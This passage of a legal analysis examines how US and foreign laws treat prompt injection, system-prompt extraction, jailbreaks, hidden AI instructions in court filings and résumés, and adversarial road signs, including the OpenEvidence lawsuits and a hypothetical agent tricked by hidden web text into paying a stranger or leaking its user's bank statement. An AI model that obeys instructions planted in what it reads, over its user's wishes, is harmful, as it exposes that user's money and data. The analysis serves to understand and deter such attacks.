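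Khanna questions whether ordinary language is a "program, information, code, or command". A hidden instruction to software seems to fit the word "command" fairly well, certainly better than stickers on a stop sign do. He also doubts whether the person who wrote the instruction causes the result when the agent decides for itself how to act. That objection is weaker if an agent is legally a tool, though the writer could still claim not to have expected what the agent did.

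Damage is again the main limit, and it depends on what the hidden text makes the agent do.

| Result | Access offence, if the author accessed the computer through the agent | Damage offence, (a)(5)(A) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends Maya's bank statement to the author | (a)(2)(C) | Unlikely, because copying isn't damage |
| The agent pays the author $5,000 | (a)(4) | Unlikely, because the bank's records are still accurate |
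| The agent deletes Maya's backups | (a)(5)(B) or (C) | Likely |
| The agent stores a false statement in its long-term memory | (a)(5)(B) or (C), if this is damage | Arguable, if the statement goes on misleading her |

This route therefore works well against sabotage and badly against theft, which is probably what most criminals would want an agent for.

Maya might also struggle to sue. She would normally have to show at least $5,000 in losses, and loss mainly means the cost of response and repair. The stolen $5,000 therefore might not count, though an investigator's bill might.

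### Defenders who plant instructions

Defenders can use the same technique. A news report quoted in a reply to Schneier's post *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes work by the security firm Tracebit, whose researchers planted instructions next to passwords and cryptographic keys stored on Amazon's cloud service. The instructions tell an intruder's AI agent to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The agent refuses and shuts down, which was often enough to stop the attack.

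Like the author of the turnip page, the defender put text on his own system, waited for a stranger's agent to read it, and made the agent depart from its user's instructions. He is probably not liable under the wording of (a)(2)(C), even if a court accepts the unwitting-tool theory, because he obtains no information from the intruder's computer.

The answer under (a)(5)(A) is less certain. The defender knowingly caused a command to reach the agent and meant to stop the agent from working. Under *Pulte Homes*, stopping someone from using a system can count as damage. The Act has no express exception for self-defence, and the intruder didn't consent.

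The defender's best reply is that the model worked as its developer intended, since it refused a request it was trained to refuse. The intruder can start another session, and nobody else's service suffers. A court that called this damage would also struggle to explain why ordinary notices are not. If a shop's website says AI agents must leave, and Maya's agent obeys, the shop has also made it depart from her instructions, but hardly anyone would call that hacking.

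A defender who wants revenge is in a much weaker position. If his planted text makes the agent delete the intruder's files, he has clearly caused damage, and the files may be on a computer the intruder has taken over from an innocent person. If the text makes the agent send back documents that identify the intruder, the defender has obtained information from a computer he had no permission to enter. A court that held the turnip page's author responsible for opening Maya's inbox would have to explain why the defender hadn't accessed the intruder's computer in the same way.

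## Which other laws have been used against crafted inputs?

People who go to court over prompt injection have mostly alleged long-established wrongs, such as using another person's identity, breaking a contract or misleading a judge. The fullest record comes from three lawsuits that OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose chatbot answers doctors' questions, filed against competitors in 2025. It accused them of gaining improper access to the chatbot to learn how it worked. All three suits ended before a court decided whether using prompt injection to obtain a system prompt is unlawful. Courts in Brazil and Connecticut did not rely on anti-hacking laws in 2026 when they punished people for hiding instructions to AI in legal documents.

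### OpenEvidence's three suits

Anyone can ask OpenEvidence's chatbot two questions a week. Healthcare providers get unlimited questions and a more powerful model, but they have to register with the ten-digit number that the US government gives each provider.

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed that February, accuses a Montreal competitor, Pathway Medical, of abusing this arrangement. It alleges that Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, registered with the number of a real medical professional in Florida. Some weeks later, he allegedly sent the chatbot dozens of messages asking for its system prompt, many worded partly as medical questions. OpenEvidence demanded in December 2024 that Pathway stop, and says Pathway used the platform again after that.

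The company claimed theft of trade secrets, violation of the CFAA, breach of contract, circumvention of copyright protection, and unfair competition under Massachusetts law. It alleged only "on information and belief" that Pathway had obtained some or all of the system prompt. Lawyers use that phrase for something they suspect but can't yet prove.

Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2025, and its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) gives a much milder account of the same events. According to Pathway, Mullie had no American number because he was a licensed doctor in Canada, and he had used his real name and email address. It said the dispute concerned one 15-minute chat, in which the chatbot kept answering that the question was outside its scope. Pathway also alleged that OpenEvidence's own staff had opened Pathway accounts with false credentials.

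No court decided whose account was right. Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors, announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit in October but kept the right to bring the claims again, and planned to pursue them in a suit it had filed against Doximity in June. OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health in California, and its lawyers announced the settlement on October 31, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

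The Doximity suit lasted longest and became the most hostile. HealthExec's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other* describes a countersuit in which Doximity accused OpenEvidence of promoting itself with false claims. Doximity also asked the court to dismiss OpenEvidence's trade secret claim, pointing out that OpenEvidence had itself alleged that "any member of the public could easily" get the same information by asking. According to Kilpatrick Townsend, OpenEvidence then dropped the trade secret claim and relied on unauthorised access and business torts. Hughes (2026) reported on October 20, in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, that the companies had settled that case too.

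### Is a system prompt secret if the chatbot will reveal it?

Other companies will probably ask courts to decide the question that OpenEvidence's abandoned claim raised. If the furniture shop sued the customer who got its chatbot to print a list of the lowest price the shop would accept for each sofa, it would have to show three things under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal statute OpenEvidence used. First, the list is valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Second, the shop took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Third, the customer acquired the list by improper means, or went on to use or disclose it.

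The price list is clearly valuable, since the customer can save $250 on one sofa. Many system prompts would be harder to defend as trade secrets. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bloomberg Law that OpenEvidence's prompt was "a really thin layer of instructions to customize an existing model" (*Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, 2025). Some developers, including Anthropic, publish their system prompts. Users can also infer parts of a system prompt, such as an instruction to cite sources, from ordinary answers.

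OpenEvidence's lead lawyer in the Doximity case took the opposite view. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, a report by the legal news site Legal.io, quotes him as calling it well established that trade secret law protects "underlying computer code". But a system prompt may be a page of English rather than code, and a court would want to know what was in it. Pathway complained that OpenEvidence had called its prompt a blueprint, a brain and a crown jewel without describing the contents, even in a sealed filing.

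The second requirement, reasonable measures, is hard to apply to anything a language model can read. OpenEvidence says it let only a handful of employees see the prompt, made staff sign confidentiality agreements, banned prompt injection in its terms of use and trained the model to resist it. Those are normal precautions, but nobody can guarantee the training will work. Kenedy and Rutledge (2025), in *AI Spills Secrets*, ask what reasonable measures could mean when a model's owner can't explain why it gave a particular answer. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, expects courts to decide at some point that a developer "did enough", even if a clever user can still get round the defences.

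OpenEvidence has a better argument here than the furniture shop. A system prompt only works if the model receives it, so OpenEvidence had to accept some risk of a leak. The shop could have kept its minimum prices in separate software that checks each offer and returns only yes or no. Because it instead pasted the list into every customer's conversation, a judge might reasonably think it made little effort to keep the prices secret.

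Even with good precautions, information is a trade secret under the statute only if others can't readily discover it by *proper* means. The prompt may not qualify if asking the chatbot cleverly is proper, because anyone could then get it lawfully, but if such asking is improper, the fact that it works doesn't count against secrecy. The shop therefore can't prove that its list was secret without addressing how the customer got it.

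### Is trickery an improper means?

The statute's examples of improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage. It expressly excludes reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it. Kenedy and Rutledge think it is unclear whether prompt injection is more like taking a machine apart, which is lawful, or breaking in to steal the blueprints.

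Pathway's motion didn't use the reverse engineering defence. In letters before the suit, Pathway had compared its questions to benchmarking, which means testing a competitor's product to see how well it performs. OpenEvidence accepted that benchmarking is lawful and likened it to buying a rival's soda and tasting it, but said prompt injection was more like sneaking into the factory to get the recipe.

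Others have made the reverse engineering argument more directly. Grimmelmann called getting a model to reveal its system prompt "a widely practiced form of AI reverse engineering" and a competitive sport. Fabio Marino, a lawyer who handles such cases, thought a claim would be difficult against someone who had legitimate access and merely asked the right questions. A ban on reverse engineering in the terms of use may not help much either. A federal court in California held in *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012) that breaking such terms doesn't make reverse engineering an improper means.

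Kilpatrick Townsend think existing cases favour the company whose prompt leaks. They rely on three in particular:

- In *E.I. duPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant and took pictures from public airspace. The Fifth Circuit held that this could be improper although they hadn't trespassed, because it fell below accepted standards of commercial morality.
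- In *Alcatel USA v. DGI Technologies* (1999), the same court ruled against a competitor that had used deception to get hold of software and then studied it for secrets.
- In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a bot copied so much of a public insurance database that no person could have collected the same amount by hand. The Eleventh Circuit held that this could be improper even though each individual query was open to anyone.

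*Compulife* seems the weakest support of the three, because the bot's operators got an unfair advantage through volume, whereas a user may extract a system prompt with one sentence. *Christopher* fits better, because the chemical company could hardly have covered its building site, and a developer can't fully secure a model. But Goldman points out that aerial photography was expensive in 1970, and today anyone can use Google Earth. If extracting system prompts is already a common pastime, a court may find it hard to call the practice a departure from commercial standards.

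*Alcatel* matters most to OpenEvidence because it involved deceiving a company to get access. If Mullie registered as somebody else, he made a false statement to OpenEvidence, and misrepresentation is on the statute's list. A judge could decide the case on that ground without addressing prompt injection. The furniture shop's customer used his own name, and if he only asked the chatbot to print its instructions, it is hard to identify anything false that he said. If he pretended to be the shop's manager, the shop would have a much stronger claim, but a court would still have to accept that lying to software is misrepresentation.

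The customer did get the list. Pathway argued that a failed attempt isn't enough for a claim, because the statute defines misappropriation as acquiring, disclosing or using a secret. In *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, Bush and Gray (September 2026) still thought courts would probably treat prompt injection as improper, but acknowledged that none had definitively resolved whether it was reverse engineering. The Doximity case had been the most obvious chance of an early answer, but it settled.

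### Is a refusal a lock?

OpenEvidence's copyright claim relied on section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which Microsoft also used against people who evaded its image filters. Congress added the section in 1998 to protect films, music and software behind digital locks. It makes it illegal to "circumvent" a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes descrambling or decrypting the work, and avoiding, bypassing or disabling the measure, without the copyright owner's permission.

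A system prompt might well qualify as a copyrighted work if somebody wrote it with enough originality. It is harder to say whether a model's refusal to print it is a measure that effectively controls access. Under the statute, such a measure must, in its ordinary operation, require the user to apply some information or process, with the owner's authority, to get to the work. A password check does this because the right password opens the file, but no authorised customer has a code that makes the model print the prompt.

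When researchers requested an exemption in its 2024 review, the US Copyright Office concluded that section 1201 doesn't prevent them from getting past a model's safeguards by adversarial prompting. According to Pathway Medical's summary, the Office reasoned that a hostile prompt is technologically indistinguishable from an ordinary one. Pathway had an obvious interest in that reading, and a court doesn't have to follow the Office, but this is the closest official statement on the question. OpenEvidence could still argue that words like "avoid" and "bypass" are broad, and that a user who rewords a request until the model complies has avoided its safeguard.

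An output filter that blocks any answer containing the system prompt would be a stronger candidate because it is separate from the model. But the statute's definition seems to require an authorised way past it, and the filter has none.

The registration check looks more like an access control, but OpenEvidence had problems there too. Pathway cited a 2024 Massachusetts decision that entering a valid username and password isn't circumvention, even if the person had no right to use them. Pathway also argued that Mullie could have asked the same questions without an account, and that section 1201 doesn't protect a work that people can also reach by an unprotected route. This second argument is less convincing because the free version ran on a different model, and the filings don't establish that both versions used the same system prompt.

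### Broken promises and lies

Contract law avoids most of these difficulties because the operator writes the rule. OpenEvidence's terms prohibited users from impersonating anyone or trying to bypass its protective measures. To win its contract claim, OpenEvidence had to show that Pathway had agreed to the terms, broken them and caused harm.

Pathway disputed the agreement. Its lawyers argued that the terms were "browsewrap", meaning terms that a website says people accept just by using it, without clicking on anything, and that Massachusetts courts don't enforce these. That argument is weaker for Mullie, who had opened an account, than for a passing visitor. Proving harm was probably a bigger obstacle for OpenEvidence, because it is hard to put a dollar value on the harm from a chat that produced only refusals. OpenEvidence had spent more than $5,000 investigating and blocking accounts, but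 Pathway denied that this was the right kind of loss for the CFAA claim.

An ordinary jailbreak violates most chatbots' terms of use, so the operator can close the account without going to court. To recover damages, the operator has to show a loss, and a forbidden social media post seldom causes a measurable one.

Fraud law concerns lies told to get money or property. Fraud is already a familiar charge when the lie fools a machine, as with the wigs used in the New Jersey unemployment fraud. A more modern example is hidden text in résumés, meant for screening software. Kilpatrick Townsend cite a study of nearly 200,000 résumés in which about 1% contained such text. More than 90% of the hidden passages were invented skills, jobs or qualifications.

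An invented degree printed in white text is still a lie, whether a person or a program reads it. The remaining passages, which tell the software to recommend the applicant, are harder to classify because an instruction isn't true or false. A prosecutor would have to argue that the whole application was deceptive because the applicant hid part of it from the employer, and would also have to show that the applicant was after money or property.

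### Hidden instructions to a court

A person who owes the reader a duty of openness can breach it by hiding text, even without making a false statement. In a Brazilian labour case, *Elisandro Martins de Barros v. Renato Ribeiro de Lima*, two lawyers used white text on a white background in a petition to instruct an AI to contest the petition only superficially. Galileu, an AI tool that judges in that court use to help draft decisions, detected the text and blocked it.

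On May 12, 2026, the court in Parauapebas fined the lawyers R$84,000 (about $16,500), or 10% of the value of the case. It also referred them to the bar association and the court's disciplinary authorities. It held that they had breached their duty of good faith and ethical conduct as soon as they inserted the command, "regardless of whether it achieved its result".

The first known American sanction came on August 6, in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in the Connecticut Superior Court, had asked for a default judgment, and the clerk had refused. In late July he filed papers with instructions in tiny white type, telling any AI model that read them to agree with him and treat the refusal as a mistake. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the file on paper.

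Spader warned Elliott to stop. Elliott kept hiding text in his filings, but he now used nonsense instead of instructions, and once a SpongeBob link. He later told the court that, as a concerned citizen, he had been auditing it to find out whether it used AI to make decisions. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that Spader found this unpersuasive.

Under Connecticut's rules, anyone who files a document, even without a lawyer, certifies that they do so in good faith. Spader held that concealed commands were incompatible with good faith. He also relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings, and compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge because the other side could neither see nor answer it.

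This comparison explains why success didn't matter. A litigant who slips a private note to a judge has behaved improperly even if the judge throws it away unread. Elliott's attempt had even less chance of working than the one in Brazil. According to *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions* (Paganini, 2026), the Connecticut court had no AI agent for him to trick.

Elliott's penalty was much lighter than the Brazilian lawyers'. His case can continue, but he can no longer file electronically and must bring paper copies to the court, where white ink has no effect. Spader took into account that Elliott had no lawyer, but found that he had acted deliberately. He contrasted this with a June decision in which the Connecticut Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had been negligent over citations invented by AI.

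Federal judges could probably reach a similar result under their own rules on good faith filings. The US patent office can strike out a deceptive document or end the proceeding. Bush and Gray warn that hidden text meant to steer a patent examiner's software could make the patent unenforceable. Whether the text worked would matter much more in that case, because a challenger would generally have to prove that the office wouldn't have granted the patent without the deception.

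These duties apply to people who file documents with a court or an agency. If a company hides an instruction in a letter demanding payment, hoping the recipient's AI will overlook a weak argument, the letter may never be filed with either, so these duties wouldn't apply. A lawyer who wrote the letter would still have professional duties, but a competitor's sales manager would not.

### What each claim has to prove

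The table compares these laws with the CFAA's main access offence. It omits requirements that are usually easy to meet, such as a connection with interstate commerce.

| Route | What the claimant or court must find | Does the trick have to work? |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, (a)(2)(C) | The person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded it, and obtained information; a victim who sues usually needs $5,000 in losses | Yes, though prosecutors can charge an attempt |
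| Trade secrets | The information was valuable and secret, the owner protected it reasonably, and the person acquired it by improper means | Usually |
| Section 1201 | The person circumvented a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work | Yes |
| Contract | The person agreed to terms, broke them and caused harm | Not to break the terms, but a failed attempt may cause no harm |
| Fraud | The person used deception to get money or property | Not for federal wire fraud; a victim who sues normally has to have relied on the lie and lost something |
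| Court sanctions | The person broke a duty owed to the court | No |

Trade secret law can apply to people whom the CFAA may not cover. The customer never entered a forbidden part of the furniture shop's computer, which could defeat a hacking charge, but a court could still decide that he got the price list by improper means. The CFAA, however, can apply even when the information isn't a trade secret. If he had used a stolen password to read a neighbour's order, the shop wouldn't need to show that the order had any commercial value.

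Most of these older claims also depend on some relationship between the two sides. OpenEvidence had terms of use and a registration form, and Elliott had a case before the court. The turnip page's author has no relationship with Maya. They have no contract, and her bank statement is private but hardly a trade secret. If his hidden text gets her agent to send him $5,000, prosecutors can consider wire fraud, especially if he wrote the text to look like it came from her. If he gets only the bank statement, a computer crime law may be the best law available.

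## How do laws outside the United States treat crafted inputs?

Many countries have separate offences for breaking into a computer, interfering with one, and using one to commit fraud. Computer fraud offences usually don't require a break-in. If hidden text on a web page makes Maya's agent send the page's author $5,000, a prosecutor in many countries could charge the author with computer fraud without proving that he accessed her computer. Altered road signs and jailbreaks are harder to fit into these laws, and whether they are crimes depends more on the country.

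### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, is the main international treaty on computer crime. About 80 countries have joined it, including the United States. Members promise to make certain conduct a crime under their own laws, with some freedom over the details. Five of the treaty's offences matter most for adversarial inputs, and all five require a person to act intentionally and "without right".

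| Offence | What the person does | What else the offence involves |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal access (Article 2) | Accesses all or part of a computer system | Countries may add conditions, such as infringing a security measure |
| Data interference (Article 4) | Damages, deletes, deteriorates, alters or suppresses data | Countries may require serious harm |
| System interference (Article 5) | Inputs or transmits data, or tampers with it | Serious hindering of the system's functioning |
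| Computer-related forgery (Article 7) | Inputs, alters, deletes or suppresses data, which results in inauthentic data | Intent that the data should pass as authentic for legal purposes |
| Computer-related fraud (Article 8) | Inputs, alters, deletes or suppresses data, or interferes with a system's functioning | Another person's loss of property, and dishonest intent to gain from it |

Only the first offence mentions access. Unlike data interference, the last three can all involve input. Someone who gives a system new false information without changing its existing records might therefore commit fraud or forgery but not data interference.

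Many countries made computer fraud a separate offence long before chatbots existed, because their ordinary fraud laws require a deceived person. A thief who sends a false payment order to a bank's computer may deceive nobody if no clerk reads it.

The altered cheque described earlier, which a bank's image recognition system reads as a higher amount, seems to fit the fraud offence well. The attacker causes false data to enter the system, intending to gain, and the bank loses money. Altering the cheque may also be forgery, because the bank relies on it for legal purposes. Make-up that fools a street camera can use a similar technique, but it takes nobody's property.

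The UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024, and more than 60 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Countries must also ratify it, and it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth does so. Its offences closely follow the Budapest Convention's, so it should change little for adversarial inputs in countries that already apply the older treaty. The new treaty's fraud article also covers deceiving a person through a computer system.

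### What counts as breaking in

The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU* sets minimum rules on attacks against information systems, and member states may go further. Britain's main anti-hacking law is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Section 202a of Germany's criminal code makes data espionage an offence, and Australia's federal computer offences are in the *Criminal Code Act 1995*. The basic access offences in these laws have different conditions.

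| Law | What the person must access without permission | Is security part of the offence? | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, Article 3 | All or part of an information system | Yes, the person must infringe a security measure | Member states must set it at two years or more |
| UK Act, section 1 | Any program or data in a computer | No | Two years |
| German code, section 202a | Specially secured data not meant for that person | Yes, the person must get round the protection | Three years |
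| Australian code, section 478.1 | Data behind an access control system | The data must have such protection | Two years |

British law defines access to data much more broadly than entering a computer. Under section 17 of the Computer Misuse Act, a person secures access to data if, by causing a computer to perform any function, he alters, copies or uses the data, or has it output in any form. The Australian definition also includes displaying data. Under both laws, a person who gets a computer to output data has accessed that data, even without entering the computer.

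The Council of Europe's *Status regarding Budapest Convention* describes Germany's section 202a as broader than the treaty's access offence, because it covers access to data whether or not the person also gets into a computer system. But the Computer Crime Research Center (2007) reported that when a parliamentary committee approved the current version, its members planned a declaration that courts should apply the new anti-hacking provisions strictly, which would narrow the offence.

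### An altered road sign

Suppose the founder in the example by Calo and colleagues had defaced stop signs in Europe or Australia. He wouldn't have accessed the competitor's car in any ordinary sense, so a prosecutor would probably turn to interference offences. None of these laws mentions stickers or cameras, so what follows applies their general wording to the case.

Article 4 of the EU directive covers seriously hindering or interrupting a system's functioning by "inputting computer data". The directive defines computer data as a representation of facts, information or concepts in a form suitable for processing. The camera's picture of a sign meets that definition, though the sign itself may not. The prosecutor would argue that the founder input this data by arranging what the camera would record. That seems slightly easier than arguing that the sign sent a transmission to the car, as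 a prosecutor might have to do under the CFAA. A court could still decide that people input data only when they send it to a system themselves.

The word "seriously" matters as much as "inputting". A car that drives through a junction and crashes has probably suffered a serious failure, but one that displays a false speed limit for a few seconds may not have. The word would also help the woman who wears anti-surveillance make-up to buy milk, because the shop's system still works on everyone else.

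Germany's computer sabotage offence, section 303b, protects data processing that is substantially important to somebody. One version covers entering or transmitting data while intending to cause damage to another person. This offence separates the two cases better than the CFAA's definition of damage does, because the founder meant to harm a competitor and the woman only wanted privacy.

Section 3 of the UK Act is broader. It applies to someone who does an unauthorised act "in relation to a computer", knows it is unauthorised, and intends to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data, even temporarily, or is reckless about doing so. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the act impaired anything. If the founder knew he had no permission to interfere with the car, his conduct easily meets most of these requirements. His best argument is that painting a sign is not an act "in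 relation to a computer".

He couldn't rely much on the fact that the car's camera was open to the street. In 2006 an English court heard the case of a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails. It held that a company's implied consent to receive email does not cover messages sent to disrupt its system. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar result in *Pulte Homes*.

If the altered sign injured somebody, section 3ZA of the UK Act might apply. It covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, which includes death, injury and disruption of transport. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act causes or risks death, or serious illness or injury. But section 3 does not require serious harm, so a court that applied it to the founder might struggle to exclude the woman's make-up.

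Kieran Tranter, a law professor at Queensland University of Technology, thought Australia's code could arguably cover adversarial attacks on machine learning. Science Times quotes him as saying that the law prohibits changing a system's code and "also potentially affecting its inputs". In one such attack, researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab stuck markings to the road to steer a Tesla Model S onto the wrong side.

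The code's wording gives him some support. Section 477.2 punishes unauthorised modification of data with up to ten years in prison. The person must know the modification is unauthorised and be reckless about whether it will impair the data's reliability. Modification includes "an addition to the data", and a person causes it if their conduct substantially contributes to it. When a car stores a false sign in its memory, the person who made the sign has arguably caused an unauthorised addition. Hiding a real sign fits the section less well, because the complaint is that the car failed to add data.

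Another Australian offence, impairing electronic communication to or from a computer (section 477.3), probably doesn't cover putting a sticker on a stop sign. The code defines electronic communication as communicating information "by means of guided or unguided electromagnetic energy". Light is electromagnetic energy, so a stop sign could be said to communicate electronically with a camera. But the offence is limited to impairment caused, directly or indirectly, by a computer carrying out a function, and a sticker changes the light before any computer is involved.

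China's Supreme People's Court has endorsed a broad reading in a case about air pollution. Officials in Xi'an had blocked the samplers of an air quality monitoring station with cotton yarn, so the station recorded less pollution than there was. In a guiding case published in 2018, which lower courts are expected to follow, the court treated this tampering with the system's physical input as damaging a computer information system. The founder did something similar, but he changed only an object in front of a camera, while the officials interfered with the monitoring equipment itself.

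A prosecutor may not need any of these theories. Britain's road traffic law, for example, already makes it an offence to interfere with traffic equipment when doing so is obviously dangerous, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

### A jailbreak by an ordinary user

A user with a valid account who gets a chatbot to write a social media post in favour of drunk driving probably doesn't commit illegal access under German law, because a newly written post is hardly specially secured data. The act doesn't fit Australia's restricted data offence either, for much the same reason.

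Under the EU directive, the prosecutor would have to treat the model's refusal as a security measure that the user infringed. Breaching the chatbot's terms of service wouldn't be enough, because a recital (an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the directive) states that such a breach should not incur criminal liability if it is the only basis for prosecution. The directive also lets member states exclude minor cases, and a single unwanted post would be a good candidate.

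The UK's Computer Misuse Act leaves more room for a prosecution. Section 17 counts using a program as access, and a user who sends a crafted input makes the computer run one. Access is unauthorised if the user lacks consent to access "of the kind in question". An operator could argue that it consented to ordinary conversation but not to requests its rules forbid. The Act does not require a security measure to have been in place.

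A court could answer that the kind of access in question was simply using the chatbot, which the operator allowed. This seems the better reading. Otherwise, anyone who knowingly broke a rule about what to ask a chatbot could face up to two years in prison.

The user is at greater legal risk if the model reveals stored information, like the furniture shop's list of its lowest prices. Under the UK Act, the customer accessed the list by getting the shop's computer to output it, even though he never opened a file. He also knew the shop wanted to keep it secret. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the case of an American Express employee who was allowed to open certain customers' accounts but had opened others. It held that permission to access some data isn't permission to access other data of the same kind. The customer's permission to read about sofas therefore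 wouldn't cover the secret prices.

In Germany and under the EU directive, the case would depend on how the shop protected the list. A separate output filter is more likely to count as a security measure than an instruction to the model is. The same question arises under Australia's requirement of an "access control system."

Some countries also punish people for obtaining dangerous material, however they get it. Under section 474.45G of the Australian code, a person can receive up to five years in prison for using the internet or a phone service to access or solicit instructions for making a firearm or explosive. The offence applies even if the instructions wouldn't produce a working device. An Australian who jailbreaks a chatbot to get such instructions might therefore commit an offence, and a court wouldn't need to decide what counts as access to a model. The code makes exceptions, including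 one for necessary and reasonable scientific or academic research.

In October 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a man of creating a malicious program after he used generative AI to help create ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Laws against creating particular harmful material come closer than access offences to Kilovaty's aim of punishing only dangerous jailbreaks, because they do not cover the post about drunk driving.

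### Hidden text that makes an agent pay

If the turnip page's hidden text makes Maya's agent send the page's author $5,000, his conduct fits the fraud offence in Article 8 of the Budapest Convention well. He causes data to enter her agent, she loses property, and he dishonestly means to gain. The offence doesn't depend on whether he accessed her bank account or whether her agent had permission to open it.

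A 2019 EU directive covers fraud, which the 2013 directive does not. It requires member states to punish people who intentionally cause a transfer of money, for unlawful gain, by interfering with an information system or introducing data without right. Japan and South Korea also have computer fraud offences that can apply when someone gives a computer improper commands to gain property, and "improper command" fairly describes the hidden text.

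Section 263a of the German Criminal Code punishes a person who, for unlawful gain, damages another's property by influencing the result of data processing. It covers incorrect programming, the use of incorrect or incomplete data, the unauthorised use of data, and other unauthorised influence on the processing.

*Computerbetrug* (Safferling, 2026) describes an August 2025 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice interpreted the unauthorised use of data. The defendant had persuaded an 82-year-old man to get into his car, then claimed to need money for his children's presents and his house. The man was frightened and handed over his bank card and PIN, though he didn't want to give him any money. The defendant withdrew €20,000 from a cash machine, and a regional court convicted him of computer fraud.

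The Federal Court of Justice rejected that conviction. It considered three possible tests of whether he had used the card data without authorisation:

- Acting against the owner's wishes isn't enough.
- Getting past a safeguard built into the computer process isn't necessary.
- The person's conduct must be equivalent to deception, so that the same withdrawal at a bank counter would legally be fraud.

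The defendant passed all of the bank's checks because he had the real card and the correct PIN, which the elderly owner had given him. It didn't matter that he had lied to get them. The court left open whether he had already committed ordinary fraud against the owner.

The second point helps a prosecutor in Maya's case, because the author's text didn't have to defeat any safeguard. The third could make the case harder to prosecute. Suppose Maya had a human assistant who read the turnip page. If the text claimed to be an unpaid bill or a message from Maya, the assistant would be deceived, and telling the same lie to software should count as equivalent. If the text only told the reader to send $5,000 to an account, it would contain no obvious lie, and the assistant would probably ignore it.

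The prosecutor could argue that the instruction falsely implies a right to give orders to Maya's agent. The prosecutor could also rely on the last method in section 263a, other unauthorised influence. In 1994 the same court upheld the use of this provision against a gambler who used illegally obtained knowledge of a slot machine's program to decide when to press a button. The poker players in *Kane* had found their bug by playing, so the German decision wouldn't necessarily apply to them.

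Cryptocurrency may be another gap in German law. In 2024, the appeal court in Braunschweig issued the first published German ruling on transferring somebody else's cryptocurrency without permission, and held that the transfer itself wasn't a crime. Nadeborn and Raedecke (2025), in *Strafbarkeitslücke beim Kryptodiebstahl*, agree that it is neither computer fraud nor forgery, though people may commit other crimes when they obtain the owner's keys. If someone's crafted text made an AI agent send cryptocurrency, his lawyer could cite that decision, but the prosecutor could reply that he had manipulated the agent before any transfer.

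British prosecutors don't need a special computer fraud offence for most such cases, because the Fraud Act 2006 covers false representations made to a machine, even if no human ever reads them. As in Germany, the text must still contain something false. Australia's federal code, for offences involving personal financial information, defines deception to include causing a computer to respond in a way the person isn't authorised to cause. New South Wales uses a similar definition in its general fraud law. A bare command to Maya's agent would satisfy that definition even if it contained no lie.

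If the agent sends the author Maya's bank statement but no money, fraud offences may not apply, and the prosecutor then has to rely on unauthorised access offences. The UK Act avoids much of the American difficulty over who accessed the inbox. Under section 1, the author only has to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure unauthorised access to data. The test in section 17 is whether he had consent to access "by him", so Maya's permission to her own agent doesn't help him. In Australia, it would be enough that his conduct substantially contributed to the access, if the inbox counts as restricted data and he had the necessary knowledge and intent.

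The EU directive and German law require that he got round a security measure, which is less clear because Maya's agent was already logged in. Under German law, a person can commit a crime through somebody else. Teichmann (2026) argues in *Mittelbare Täterschaft durch kompromittierte Systeme* that existing rules on who commits an offence are adequate for compromised computer systems. But those rules would only attribute the agent's actions to the input's author. The prosecutor would still have to identify the protection he got round.

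These differences can matter even when Maya and the author live in different countries. The EU directive requires each member state to claim jurisdiction over attacks on systems in its territory, wherever the attacker is. British courts can also hear an access case if the computer holding the data was in their part of the United Kingdom. But countries often refuse to extradite someone for conduct that isn't a crime under their own law. An author in Germany might therefore be easier to extradite for taking Maya's money than for taking her bank statement.

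## Must the makers of AI systems defend against crafted inputs?

Even if prosecutors could charge the author of the turnip page, they might never find him. The companies behind Maya's agent are much easier to find, and they decided what it could do. In the United States, their duty to make it resist hidden instructions depends mostly on general rules about unfair business practices and negligence. The European Union has more specific rules, but it has postponed the most explicit one until December 2027.

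### Requiring resilience without calling the attack hacking

Calo and colleagues worried that security duties might have the same gap as the criminal law. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, takes action against companies with poor security, but in its cases up to 2018 it assumed that an attacker breaks in and exposes personal information. A carmaker that only had to prevent break-ins might protect its software well and do nothing about stickers on stop signs.

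Calo and colleagues suggested that the FTC could treat weak resistance to known adversarial techniques as a separate kind of unfair practice. The law seems to allow this. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This test concerns the company's conduct and its customers' losses, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker entered a computer. They didn't try to say how easy a product must be to trick before selling it becomes unfair.

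### The Guess case

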